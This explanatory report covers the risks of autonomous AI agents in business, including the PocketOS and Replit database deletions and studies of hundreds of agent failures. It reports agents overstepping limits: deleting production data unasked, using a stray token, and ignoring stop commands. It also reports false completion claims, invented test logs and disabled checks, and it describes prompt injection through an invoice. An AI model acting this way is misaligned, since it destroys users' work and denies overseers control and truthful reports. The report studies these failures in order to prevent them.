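# Risks from autonomous AI agents in manufacturing, software development and business services

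## How AI agents work in software teams, offices and factories

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools that change things such as files, accounts or machines. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of program that chatbots use. A chatbot can draft an email to a supplier, while an agent with the right tools can also send it and pay the supplier's invoice. Companies now use agents to write and release software, run cloud systems, answer customers, process orders and, on a smaller scale, help run factories, often with nobody checking each step.

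The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product (the "provider" in European Union law). The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations. An insurer that buys a customer-service agent from a software firm is a deployer, and a software firm that uses its own agent in-house is both a developer and a deployer. An incident is an event in which an agent's action causes harm, and a near miss is one in which the action could have caused harm but did not.

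### The agent loop

An office clerk might tell an agent to check a €1,840 invoice that a supplier has emailed and to pay it if it is correct.

The software around the model first gives it the clerk's instruction, the text of the email and a list of available tools. The model then writes a plan, perhaps to find the purchase order, compare the two amounts and schedule the payment. Next it writes a tool call, a short structured request such as "look up purchase order 5521". The model can only produce text, so the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. If the order was for €1,480, which doesn't match the invoice, the model changes the plan and calls the email tool to ask the supplier about the difference. When a corrected invoice arrives, the agent repeats the process and this time calls the payment tool. It stops when the model's output marks the task as complete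 or the software reaches a limit on steps or time.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), written for the UK government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, sorts tools into three groups: perception, reasoning and action. In this example, looking up the order is perception, comparing the amounts is reasoning, and sending the email or the money is action. An agent without action tools can still mislead the clerk, but it cannot pay anyone.

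Each pass through the loop depends on what the agent read in the previous one. If the lookup returns another supplier's order, the later steps use the wrong amount. The model also receives the clerk's instruction and the supplier's invoice as one body of text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a line in the invoice about a new bank account might lead the agent to change the payment details.

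### Autonomy depends on the configuration

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person is involved again. In the invoice example, with the same model, tools and invoice, the clerk could approve every tool call, approve only the payment, or see a list of payments at the end of the month. If the agent misreads the amount, a clerk who checks every call can reject the call with a click, while a clerk who sees only the monthly list has to ask the supplier for money back.

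Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents from public databases and concluded that what people could see, stop and undo depended on this configuration and not only on the model. The databases are built largely on press reports, so the cases cannot show which configuration fails more often. In one case, a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. An approval gate, where the system blocks an action until a person approves it, would have held the order.

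Deployers often choose these settings in a configuration file. Stein's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it acts or run in a mode that skips the requests. Stein treats an agent's ability to break a large goal into parts and keep track of them over a long period as a separate property, which depends on the model and its memory. A model that loses track of its task after five steps will not get far even if nobody interrupts it, whereas a stronger one under the same settings can complete a lot of work, or do a lot of damage, before anyone looks. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes.

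### What agents can touch

In software teams, agents fix bugs, write tests, review changes and release new versions. They need access to the code, a command line and often the cloud account that hosts the company's product. The risk depends largely on whether an agent is working on a test copy or on the production system, the live system that customers or machines depend on. Sometimes the only barrier between the two is a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. In April 2026, a coding agent with the wrong credential deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. The usual precaution is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. An agent repairing a test copy would then have no credential for the production database.

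Office agents sort email, update customer records, answer complaints, and handle orders and refunds. The public tools that Stein catalogued include some that manage permissions across a company's Google Workspace and others that operate Odoo, a suite of business software. The number of published tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, which offers fewer ways to reverse a transfer. Such payments are therefore a likely source of irreversible actions, which nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or effort. Deleting the only copy of a file and emailing a customer's medical details to a stranger are also irreversible.

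Factories use agents partly for the same kind of office work. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that makers of cars, aircraft and semiconductors are using agents in supply chain and inventory management and in the manufacturing process. An agent that reorders parts changes purchasing records, but agents can also act on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Mistakes there can injure people, for example when an agent changes an oven's temperature or sends a robot arm along a new path.

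Plants rely on safety functions, which are independent mechanisms that bring a machine or process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. For example, a light barrier stops a robot when a person steps through it. The mechanism must also be independent of the AI agent, because a barrier whose settings the agent can change does not reliably protect people from the agent's mistakes.

### How widely companies use them

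No public source counts all the AI agents in use at work. Of the two largest recent sources, one covers tools and the other covers opinions, and neither includes direct observations of what agents do inside companies.

Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects agents to outside software. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and packages made mainly for that work drew 90% of downloads. Over the same period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. However, downloaded tools may go unused. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages and warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

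The data includes few industrial tools. They share a catch-all category with logistics, healthcare, public safety and several other fields, and the whole category makes up about 5% of the tools. This is weak evidence that factories make little use of agents, because manufacturers have little reason to publish the software that connects agents to their control systems.

Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. By function, 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The manufacturing figure understates use among manufacturers because its denominator includes banks and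 consultancies. All these figures rely on employees' accounts of their employers, and "scaling" doesn't measure how autonomous the agents are, so a company can count as scaling agents whether a clerk approves every payment or nobody does.

The public record of failures is similarly uneven. It includes hundreds of documented cases from software development and fewer from business services. For manufacturing, it consists mostly of standards, lawsuits and official warnings.

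### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right will fail most 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of those tasks, it would need to get about 99.99% of steps right.

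The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at step 10 does not change the chance of a mistake at step 11. It also assumes that nobody can repair an error, so a single one ruins the task. Neither assumption holds for real agents, and their results can be well above or well below the formula's estimate.

Catching and repairing errors early makes a large difference to whether an agent gets through a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple model in which a run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In its example, which uses illustrative values rather than measured ones, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never repairs errors, about 11% of runs get through 100 steps without failing. If it has a 50% chance of repairing a contaminated run at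 each step, about 77% do.

In one experiment, agents also did better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked office-style tasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them singly, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of chains of 20. It completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate task in a chain. The researchers, who work at the software vendor Postman, think the rest arises because a model that copes with the early tasks in a given system tends to cope with the later ones. The 72.7% figure comes from only eleven simulated systems and has an uncertainty range of 45.5% to 90.9%, but even the bottom of that range is above the prediction.

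*Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, found that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if steps failed independently, and attributes this to positively correlated errors. That explanation seems incomplete, because when errors cluster, the same number of errors falls on fewer runs and more runs are free of them. For reliability to fall faster than it would with independent errors, later steps must be harder or the agent must get worse during the run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes one way an agent might get worse. Software that compresses the record of a long run can drop a safety rule from the original instructions, because the rule doesn't come up again until the agent breaks it.

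Agents' errors cluster, which affects how much damage they do. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs step by step. A wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and after a first mistake the agent completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. Coding agents recovered more often than agents operating a computer because they got more feedback from their environment. A coding agent can see from a failed test that something is wrong, whereas an email system will report a message as sent even if it went to the wrong customer.

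An agent can make a serious error and still complete its task. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The agent then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

### Why a 50% success rate says little about reliable work

The best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon, is based on a success rate too low for many business tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore fails half of its eight-hour tasks, and few companies would accept that failure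 rate in a payroll system. For the models tested in the paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. METR did not have enough data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a way to extrapolate to higher reliability. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work in a task, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR fits a different curve, which gives between one and five minutes when combined with METR's ratios. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data and differ by more than a factor of five.

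In 2026, Ord himself dropped the assumption of constant risk and concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the time-horizon curve cannot show this. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that an agent completes are mostly ones that are easy for it. This mix of difficulty can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

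A company deploying an agent can learn more by running it repeatedly on the same task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A 50% success rate therefore more often reflects a mix of tasks that the agent nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails than an even chance on each task. A company cannot tell from the average which kind of task processing its own invoices would be.

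Wan and colleagues ran every task five times. All 19 models scored between 85% and 92% when a task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, but between 42% and 86% when all five had to succeed. The first measure suits a programmer who can discard four bad drafts, while an agent with access to live payments needs to be judged by the second, because trying again doesn't undo a wrong transfer.

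## The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent that PocketOS was using deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

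PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gave that company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each had reason to place the fault elsewhere, and neither account includes the agent's full log. Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the sequence of events but differ over the token and the backups.

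### What the agent did

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, the company's test copy of its software, when it ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane does not describe further. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume (a virtual disk), although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do this, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. It searched for one and, in a file unrelated to the task, found an API token, which lets a program send commands to a service. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation on the account.

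The agent then sent Railway a single delete command with the ID of the volume that held the production database. The backups PocketOS could see in Railway's dashboard belonged to the same volume. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the command at once. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. Neither account explains how an agent working on the test copy came to use the ID of a live volume.

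The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

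### How long the disruption lasted and what Railway recovered

The deletion almost certainly happened on 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Crane, who posted about it on Saturday 25 April, wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before the incident. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) instead puts the deletion on 25 April, the day of Crane's post.

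PocketOS's complete outage was probably shorter than 30 hours, though Crane doesn't say how much shorter. The "30-hour outage" in many reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, is a misreading. Crane had waited 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover the data, and when he wrote that, PocketOS was already running again on the old backup. Three months of data were missing for longer, about two days.

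Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the recovery took 30 minutes, but they count from their direct contact that day. Crane had already alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper had replied. A company planning for a similar failure should assume that recovery will take two days.

Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Crane confirmed the recovery but did not publish a count of records. The OECD summary lists significant data loss and does not mention the recovery. On the available evidence, PocketOS was without three months of data for a weekend but permanently lost little or none of it.

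The data survived because Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case hardware fails or a data centre is destroyed, even for customers who have not set up backups. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's command also deleted the entries for the backups, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard. He does not say outright which copy Railway restored.

### The barriers between the agent and the data

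Four barriers might have prevented the loss, and three companies had some control over them.

| Barrier | Who controlled it | Would it have been enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent | PocketOS (project rules) and Anysphere (Cursor's built-in instructions) | Only if the model followed them |
| Scope of the token | Railway designed the options; PocketOS created the token and left it in a file | Yes, if the token allowed only domain changes |
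| Confirmation before deletion | Railway in its API; Anysphere and PocketOS inside Cursor | Yes, if a person had to confirm and could see that the volume was live |
| Backups away from the volume | Railway for its standard backups; PocketOS for any copies of its own | It would have limited the permanent loss but not prevented the interruption |

The rules were weaker than Crane suggests. The rule the agent later quoted prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at a cloud provider is not a git command. A sensible reader would extend the rule to cover such a deletion, but an agent could have followed its literal wording and still deleted the database.

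Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access can be limited. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear and that the easiest option gave the broadest access.

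Crane therefore seems to be wrong that tokens cannot be limited to one environment, but largely right that they cannot be limited to certain operations. None of the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limits its holder to one kind of action, and finer permissions exist only in a separate login method for third-party apps. PocketOS used the token to manage web domains, presumably for its live service, and so would have needed access to the production environment. Even a token limited to that environment could have deleted the production volume.

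Crane also wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, would not meet this requirement, because an agent can send the name as easily as the delete command. A text message to a person would work better, provided it described what was on the volume. Otherwise, someone who knew the agent was working on the test copy might well approve the deletion of "volume 3d2c42fb".

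Cursor could also have stopped the command. Crane quotes its documentation, which describes guardrails that can keep commands from destroying production environments. He doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands, so it is unclear whether a guardrail failed or was switched off.

A delay before deletion would have been more dependable than a confirmation, because it doesn't rely on anyone paying attention at the right moment. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard recoverable for 48 hours. In a separate engineering post, Abdelwahab describes how the software marks a volume and schedules the actual deletion for later. The agent used an older part of the API that skipped this delay.

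PocketOS could not change how Railway's API handled deletions, but it could have kept the token out of the project's files and stored a daily copy of the database with another company. The copy would have limited the loss to a day of bookings. Crane's conclusion that the failures of Cursor and Railway had made the loss "inevitable" therefore goes too far. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but a customer who sees a feature called "backups" has little reason to look that up.

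### Why an instruction is not a restriction

A rule in a prompt is only part of the text from which the model generates its output. It makes some outputs less likely, but not impossible. If the model outputs a delete command, the software around the model sends it unless someone has programmed that software to check first.

A technical restriction works outside the model. If a token permits only domain changes, Railway's server checks each request against the token's permissions and rejects a deletion, regardless of what the model has written.

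The difference between giving an agent a rule and restricting its token grows with use. If, for illustration, a rule reduced the chance of a destructive command to one in 100,000 tool calls, a company whose agents make 5,000 calls a day would still see such a command about every 20 days. If the agents' token cannot delete anything, there will be no deletions through it, however many calls they make. A company can also test the token by trying to delete something with it, whereas it can only estimate how often a model will follow a rule.

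Restrictions can also fail. Cursor markets its Plan Mode as limiting the agent to reading until a person approves its plan. Crane recounts a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team later admitted to a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. The user had only an instruction in place at that moment, despite believing there was a technical barrier.

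A restriction also covers only the route it is placed on. The credential mismatch had in effect stopped PocketOS's agent until it found another token. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's disk, and he claims that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" through it. That may be true, but the connection wouldn't have helped PocketOS while a token with full access was still in a file, because the agent could still have used that token to call the API directly, as it did.

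Written rules are still worth having because they take almost no effort to add and can prevent mistakes that nobody thought to build a restriction against. But they are a poor choice as the only protection against an irreversible action.

### Replit's agent in July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent made by Replit, which sells an online coding service, had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin was building an application with the agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on any changes, but the agent still ran a database command that wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

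In a software company, a code freeze usually comes with a lock on the release system. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which still had full access to the live database. Replit had not separated the test database from the live one, so its agent, unlike PocketOS's, didn't need to find a stray token. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the two databases and a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change code. Replit could make these changes alone because it supplied both the agent and the hosting, whereas PocketOS had bought its agent and hosting from different companies.

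When Lemkin asked the agent whether he could get the data back, it replied that Replit's rollback function would not work. He tried the function anyway, and it restored the data. Crane faced a similar problem when Railway's dashboard showed no recent backups. In both cases the first information about the damage was wrong, and the user needed to check with the provider or try the recovery himself.

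### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the database. It answered that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as the agent going on the record, and much of the press coverage did the same, including *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

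The model produced this answer as it produces any other text, from the conversation so far, which by then contained the rules, the command, its result and Crane's question. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation of such a conversation. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to write what the user seems to want. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match what caused the command.

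Parts of the answer are easy to check, because Crane has the command and knows that he never asked for a deletion. The claim that the agent had assumed the deletion would affect only the test copy is harder to check, because it is about what led to the command. It may well be true, but most people would guess the same thing after reading the log, so the model could have written it whatever the real cause was. The statement about violating every principle is an exaggeration, since the one rule the model quoted at length was about git.

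Logs are better evidence, especially any text the model wrote before it sent the command. An experiment would be better still. Anysphere or PocketOS could recreate the situation with a dummy database, run the agent a hundred times and count the deletions, then repeat the runs with the stray token removed or the rule reworded to see which change made a difference. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports such a test.

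A company that takes the confession at face value will also try the wrong fix, which is to make the agent more obedient, perhaps by adding rules in capital letters. PocketOS's agent deleted the database even though one of the rules it repeated in its answer was already in capitals and included a swear word.

### Responses and changes

Crane directed most of his anger at Railway, and in his first post he said he had contacted lawyers. After the recovery, he praised Cooper for acting quickly. He told ABC News that he remained "extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it every day, but that he had thought he was protected. Computing reports that other people on X blamed PocketOS for giving an agent work that could affect real data.

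ABC News asked Cursor, which built the agent, and Anthropic, which built the model, for comment. Tom's Hardware found no statement from either company when it later covered the recovery, so the public has no account from them and cannot tell whether either changed anything.

Within days, Railway delayed deletions through the API by 48 hours, as in the dashboard, and applied the same delay to a volume's backups. PocketOS would now have two days to cancel the same command. Railway also promised to make the access level of each token clearer, but Abdelwahab does not announce tokens limited to particular operations. Customers were asking for narrower tokens in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a support thread started by the user sungkhum.

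Cooper also promoted a product called Guardrails, which he called "very topical" and which lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members. Abdelwahab lists two policies for it, which restrict public web domains and public network connections. Neither would have blocked the deletion of a volume.

The new delay protects volumes but not the data inside them. Some weeks later, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asking for help after a command inside a live database had wiped its contents. The customer did not say in the post whether a person or an agent ran the command. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked Railway to check its disaster backups. The reply was that Railway could not undo commands inside a database, because the volume was intact, and that there was nothing to restore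 without backups set up by the customer. An agent with the database password could do the same damage without calling Railway's API.

Such failures have continued with newer models. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data.

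## What studies of hundreds of agent failures found

The PocketOS and Replit cases show how an agent can destroy a database, but two cases are too few to tell whether deletion is a typical failure. In 2026, researchers published three much larger collections of failures, drawn from bug reports, logs of coding sessions and press coverage. Each kind of source captures different failures, which explains much of the difference between the results.

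### Failures that users reported on GitHub

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers harm during ordinary use, not attacks. It started with 16,586 issues, which are public reports that users file with a program's maintainers, from the code-sharing site GitHub. The issues concerned 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety problem, which left 789. Three people read those and confirmed 547, discarding feature requests, setup mistakes and bugs that didn't affect anyone's work.

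Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures, about 60%, in the top two levels of a five-point severity scale. They rated 176 as high, meaning severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and 150 as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm. The five largest categories were:

| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | Told only to add code, an agent changed a configuration file, and the system no longer started |
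| Destructive operations | 134 | An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | An agent left its permitted folder and changed files in a separate project |
| Losing track of context | 89 | An agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file and proposed rebuilding a login system that already worked |
| Unsupported claims of completion | 86 | An agent reported that it had undone an unauthorised change when it had not |

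An incident can fall into several categories. Al Hasan and Biswas call the last category "deception", but they use the word for claims made without evidence, without implying intent. They separately count 53 incidents in which the agent produced false evidence, such as an invented test log, and 50 in which it presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound. False reports make other failures worse, because a developer who relies on the agent's summary has no reason to look for a deleted file.

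More than 65% of the incidents happened while agents were fixing bugs or doing setup and configuration, both of which involve changing files and settings. About two-thirds of the failures in these tasks were of high or critical severity. In documentation and optimisation tasks, more than half of the failures were in the lower three severity levels.

Al Hasan and Biswas's data support the claim that a reported failure is more likely to be severe if the task involved changing things. The data don't establish their broader conclusion that the risk of a catastrophic failure rises with an agent's access. If developers used agents for bug fixing and setup two-thirds of the time, those tasks would produce about two-thirds of the failures even if they were no riskier than others. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate the risk per task.

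The most common contributing factor, assigned to 244 incidents, was that the agent put its main task ahead of a restriction. In 141 incidents, the agent handled security-critical material as if it were ordinary text. For example, one developer asked an agent to find out why a service was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, found some in a settings file and put them into a request, which exposed them in an outside company's logs. PocketOS's agent also searched for a credential when it ran into an access problem. Another 122 incidents involved shortcuts that removed the symptom of a problem, such as disabling a check that kept failing.

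These factors are less certain than the categories. Users' reports rarely include a full log, so the researchers had to infer causes from what users wrote. Some of the evidence is agents' own confessions, which are weak evidence here, as in the PocketOS case. Al Hasan and Biswas also examined 15 incidents and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it. The sample is too small for a reliable ratio, but it suggests that a better model would not prevent all of these failures.

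The most common consequence, in 411 incidents, was that a system stopped working or worked less well. Users lost data in 170 incidents, had a security breach in 101 and lost money in 48.

### A $2,400 bill for 35 megabytes of data

In one costly incident, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a development environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a 35-megabyte dataset, about the size of a dozen phone photos. The agent deleted nothing and broke no rule, but it chose an enterprise-grade database for $375 a month and created duplicate storage accounts and application services. It had not checked the size of the dataset, the cost of each pricing tier or which services the developer already had.

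The task appeared to have gone well, and the agent did not warn the developer about the cost. Six months later, the developer discovered a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. The database alone would account for $2,250 of the bill.

This developer had half a year to stop the agent, compared with nine seconds for PocketOS. Checking the first monthly statement would have limited the loss to a few hundred dollars. An approval step that showed the price might also have helped, and a hard spending limit on the account would have capped the bill.

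Al Hasan and Biswas rated the incident critical, although the harm built up over months and was hardly "immediate". They found only one other case of an agent setting up far more computing capacity than a task needed. Such cases are probably more common, because users can report one only after they notice the bill and trace it to the agent.

### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

Filing a GitHub issue takes effort, so people seldom report minor failures that way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead examines logs that developers had made public. The logs cover 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 code repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. The paper counts an episode whenever a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done.

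OpenAI's GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes from the logs. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

In 10.2% of the episodes, the agent did more than the developer asked. That is about 1,640 episodes, so at most 8% of sessions contained a visible case. Sometimes the developer had only asked a question about the code, and the agent took it as permission to make changes. In other cases, the agent turned a small task into a large one by adding infrastructure nobody had requested. In 39% of these episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted.

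Agents broke an explicit constraint much more often, in 38.3% of episodes. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow a single column to be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration process. Agents misread the developer's intent in 27.0% of episodes and gave false reports about their own work in 22.6%. Some episodes counted towards more than one category.

The logs are less informative about why this happened. Tang and colleagues attribute almost three-quarters of the broken constraints to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received, an explanation that largely restates the problem. They could not determine a cause for 27% of all episodes.

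Most episodes did little damage. In 90.5%, the developer lost only time and trust, and in another 8.4% the damage was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In these, for example, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. At that rate, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would have one roughly every two days, but its work may differ from these sessions and the count may be inaccurate. GPT-5.4 also assigned the severity ratings, and in a check of 100 episodes, its ratings matched the human reviewers' final ratings only 64% of the time.

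The logs show a resolution for only 1,504 episodes. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Agents may correct their own mistakes more often than this, because an episode enters the data only if a developer objects. That excludes most errors that agents fix before anyone complains, as well as those that developers fix themselves without objecting.

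Tang and colleagues argue that the damage stayed small partly because developers were watching and stepped in. A comparison of agents in code editors and on the command line gives this some support. People tend to work closely with agents in an editor and to delegate larger jobs to agents on the command line. Among episodes that damaged a system, 7.8% on the command line affected something outside the project, compared with 1.6% in editors. But the two groups also used different agents for different work, so closer supervision may not explain the difference.

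The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of those episodes, but did not necessarily become more frequent. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than adherence to a developer's restrictions, because whether code works is easier to measure.

### How the same failure changes with autonomy

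Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied what people could know, see, stop and undo when an agent failed. They searched two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and read the news reports behind 950 candidate incidents. They excluded 255 and sorted the remaining 695 into 12 failure modes.

They also coded each incident by autonomy. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person was involved in everything the system did. In the other 242, the system made decisions and acted on them while people delegated, approved or observed. The collection extends beyond office and coding agents to companion chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot, and many of the low-autonomy cases involve systems that only produced text or images.

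All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. Three of them show how.

**An error goes unnoticed.** The consultancy Deloitte delivered a report costing A$440,000 to an Australian government department. It contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which a language model had helped to produce. An academic outside the firm spotted them after publication. In a case involving more autonomy, an agent from Lovable, which builds web applications from written descriptions, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The people whose records were exposed had never seen the code, so they couldn't check it the way a reader could check the Deloitte report's references.

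**An attempt to stop the system fails.** Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that it continued to make sexual advances after they had rejected them. In a high-autonomy case, an agent called OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the email of an alignment director at Meta. It kept deleting after she sent stop commands from her phone, and more than 200 emails were permanently lost before she reached her computer and ended the program. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot that managed faults kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and the company could not recover the cost of those visits by switching the bot off.

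**In some cases, nobody can repair the harm.** Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but it returned after three days. A more autonomous system can also destroy what is needed to undo the harm. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing temporary files for one project when it deleted everything on a drive, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. An agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that member's place. The member had never used the agent and had no way to give it instructions.

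Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than preventing it. Their counts support this only weakly. They developed their categories from a collection in which about two-thirds of the incidents were low-autonomy, and categories as broad as "an error goes unnoticed" will fit almost any system. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products. The individual cases are better evidence because they show why a system's actions are harder to undo than the text it writes.

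Approval gates do not solve all of this either. A gate may be missing for the one action that matters, or people may get used to clicking "approve". An agent may also inherit the access of the person whose approval it needs, as reportedly happened with Amazon's Kiro.

Wang and colleagues recommend more controls that fall between letting an agent run freely and switching it off, such as limits set before it starts and actions designed to be reversible. They also propose testing different configurations with the same model and task, but did not run such a test.

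### Where the studies agree and differ

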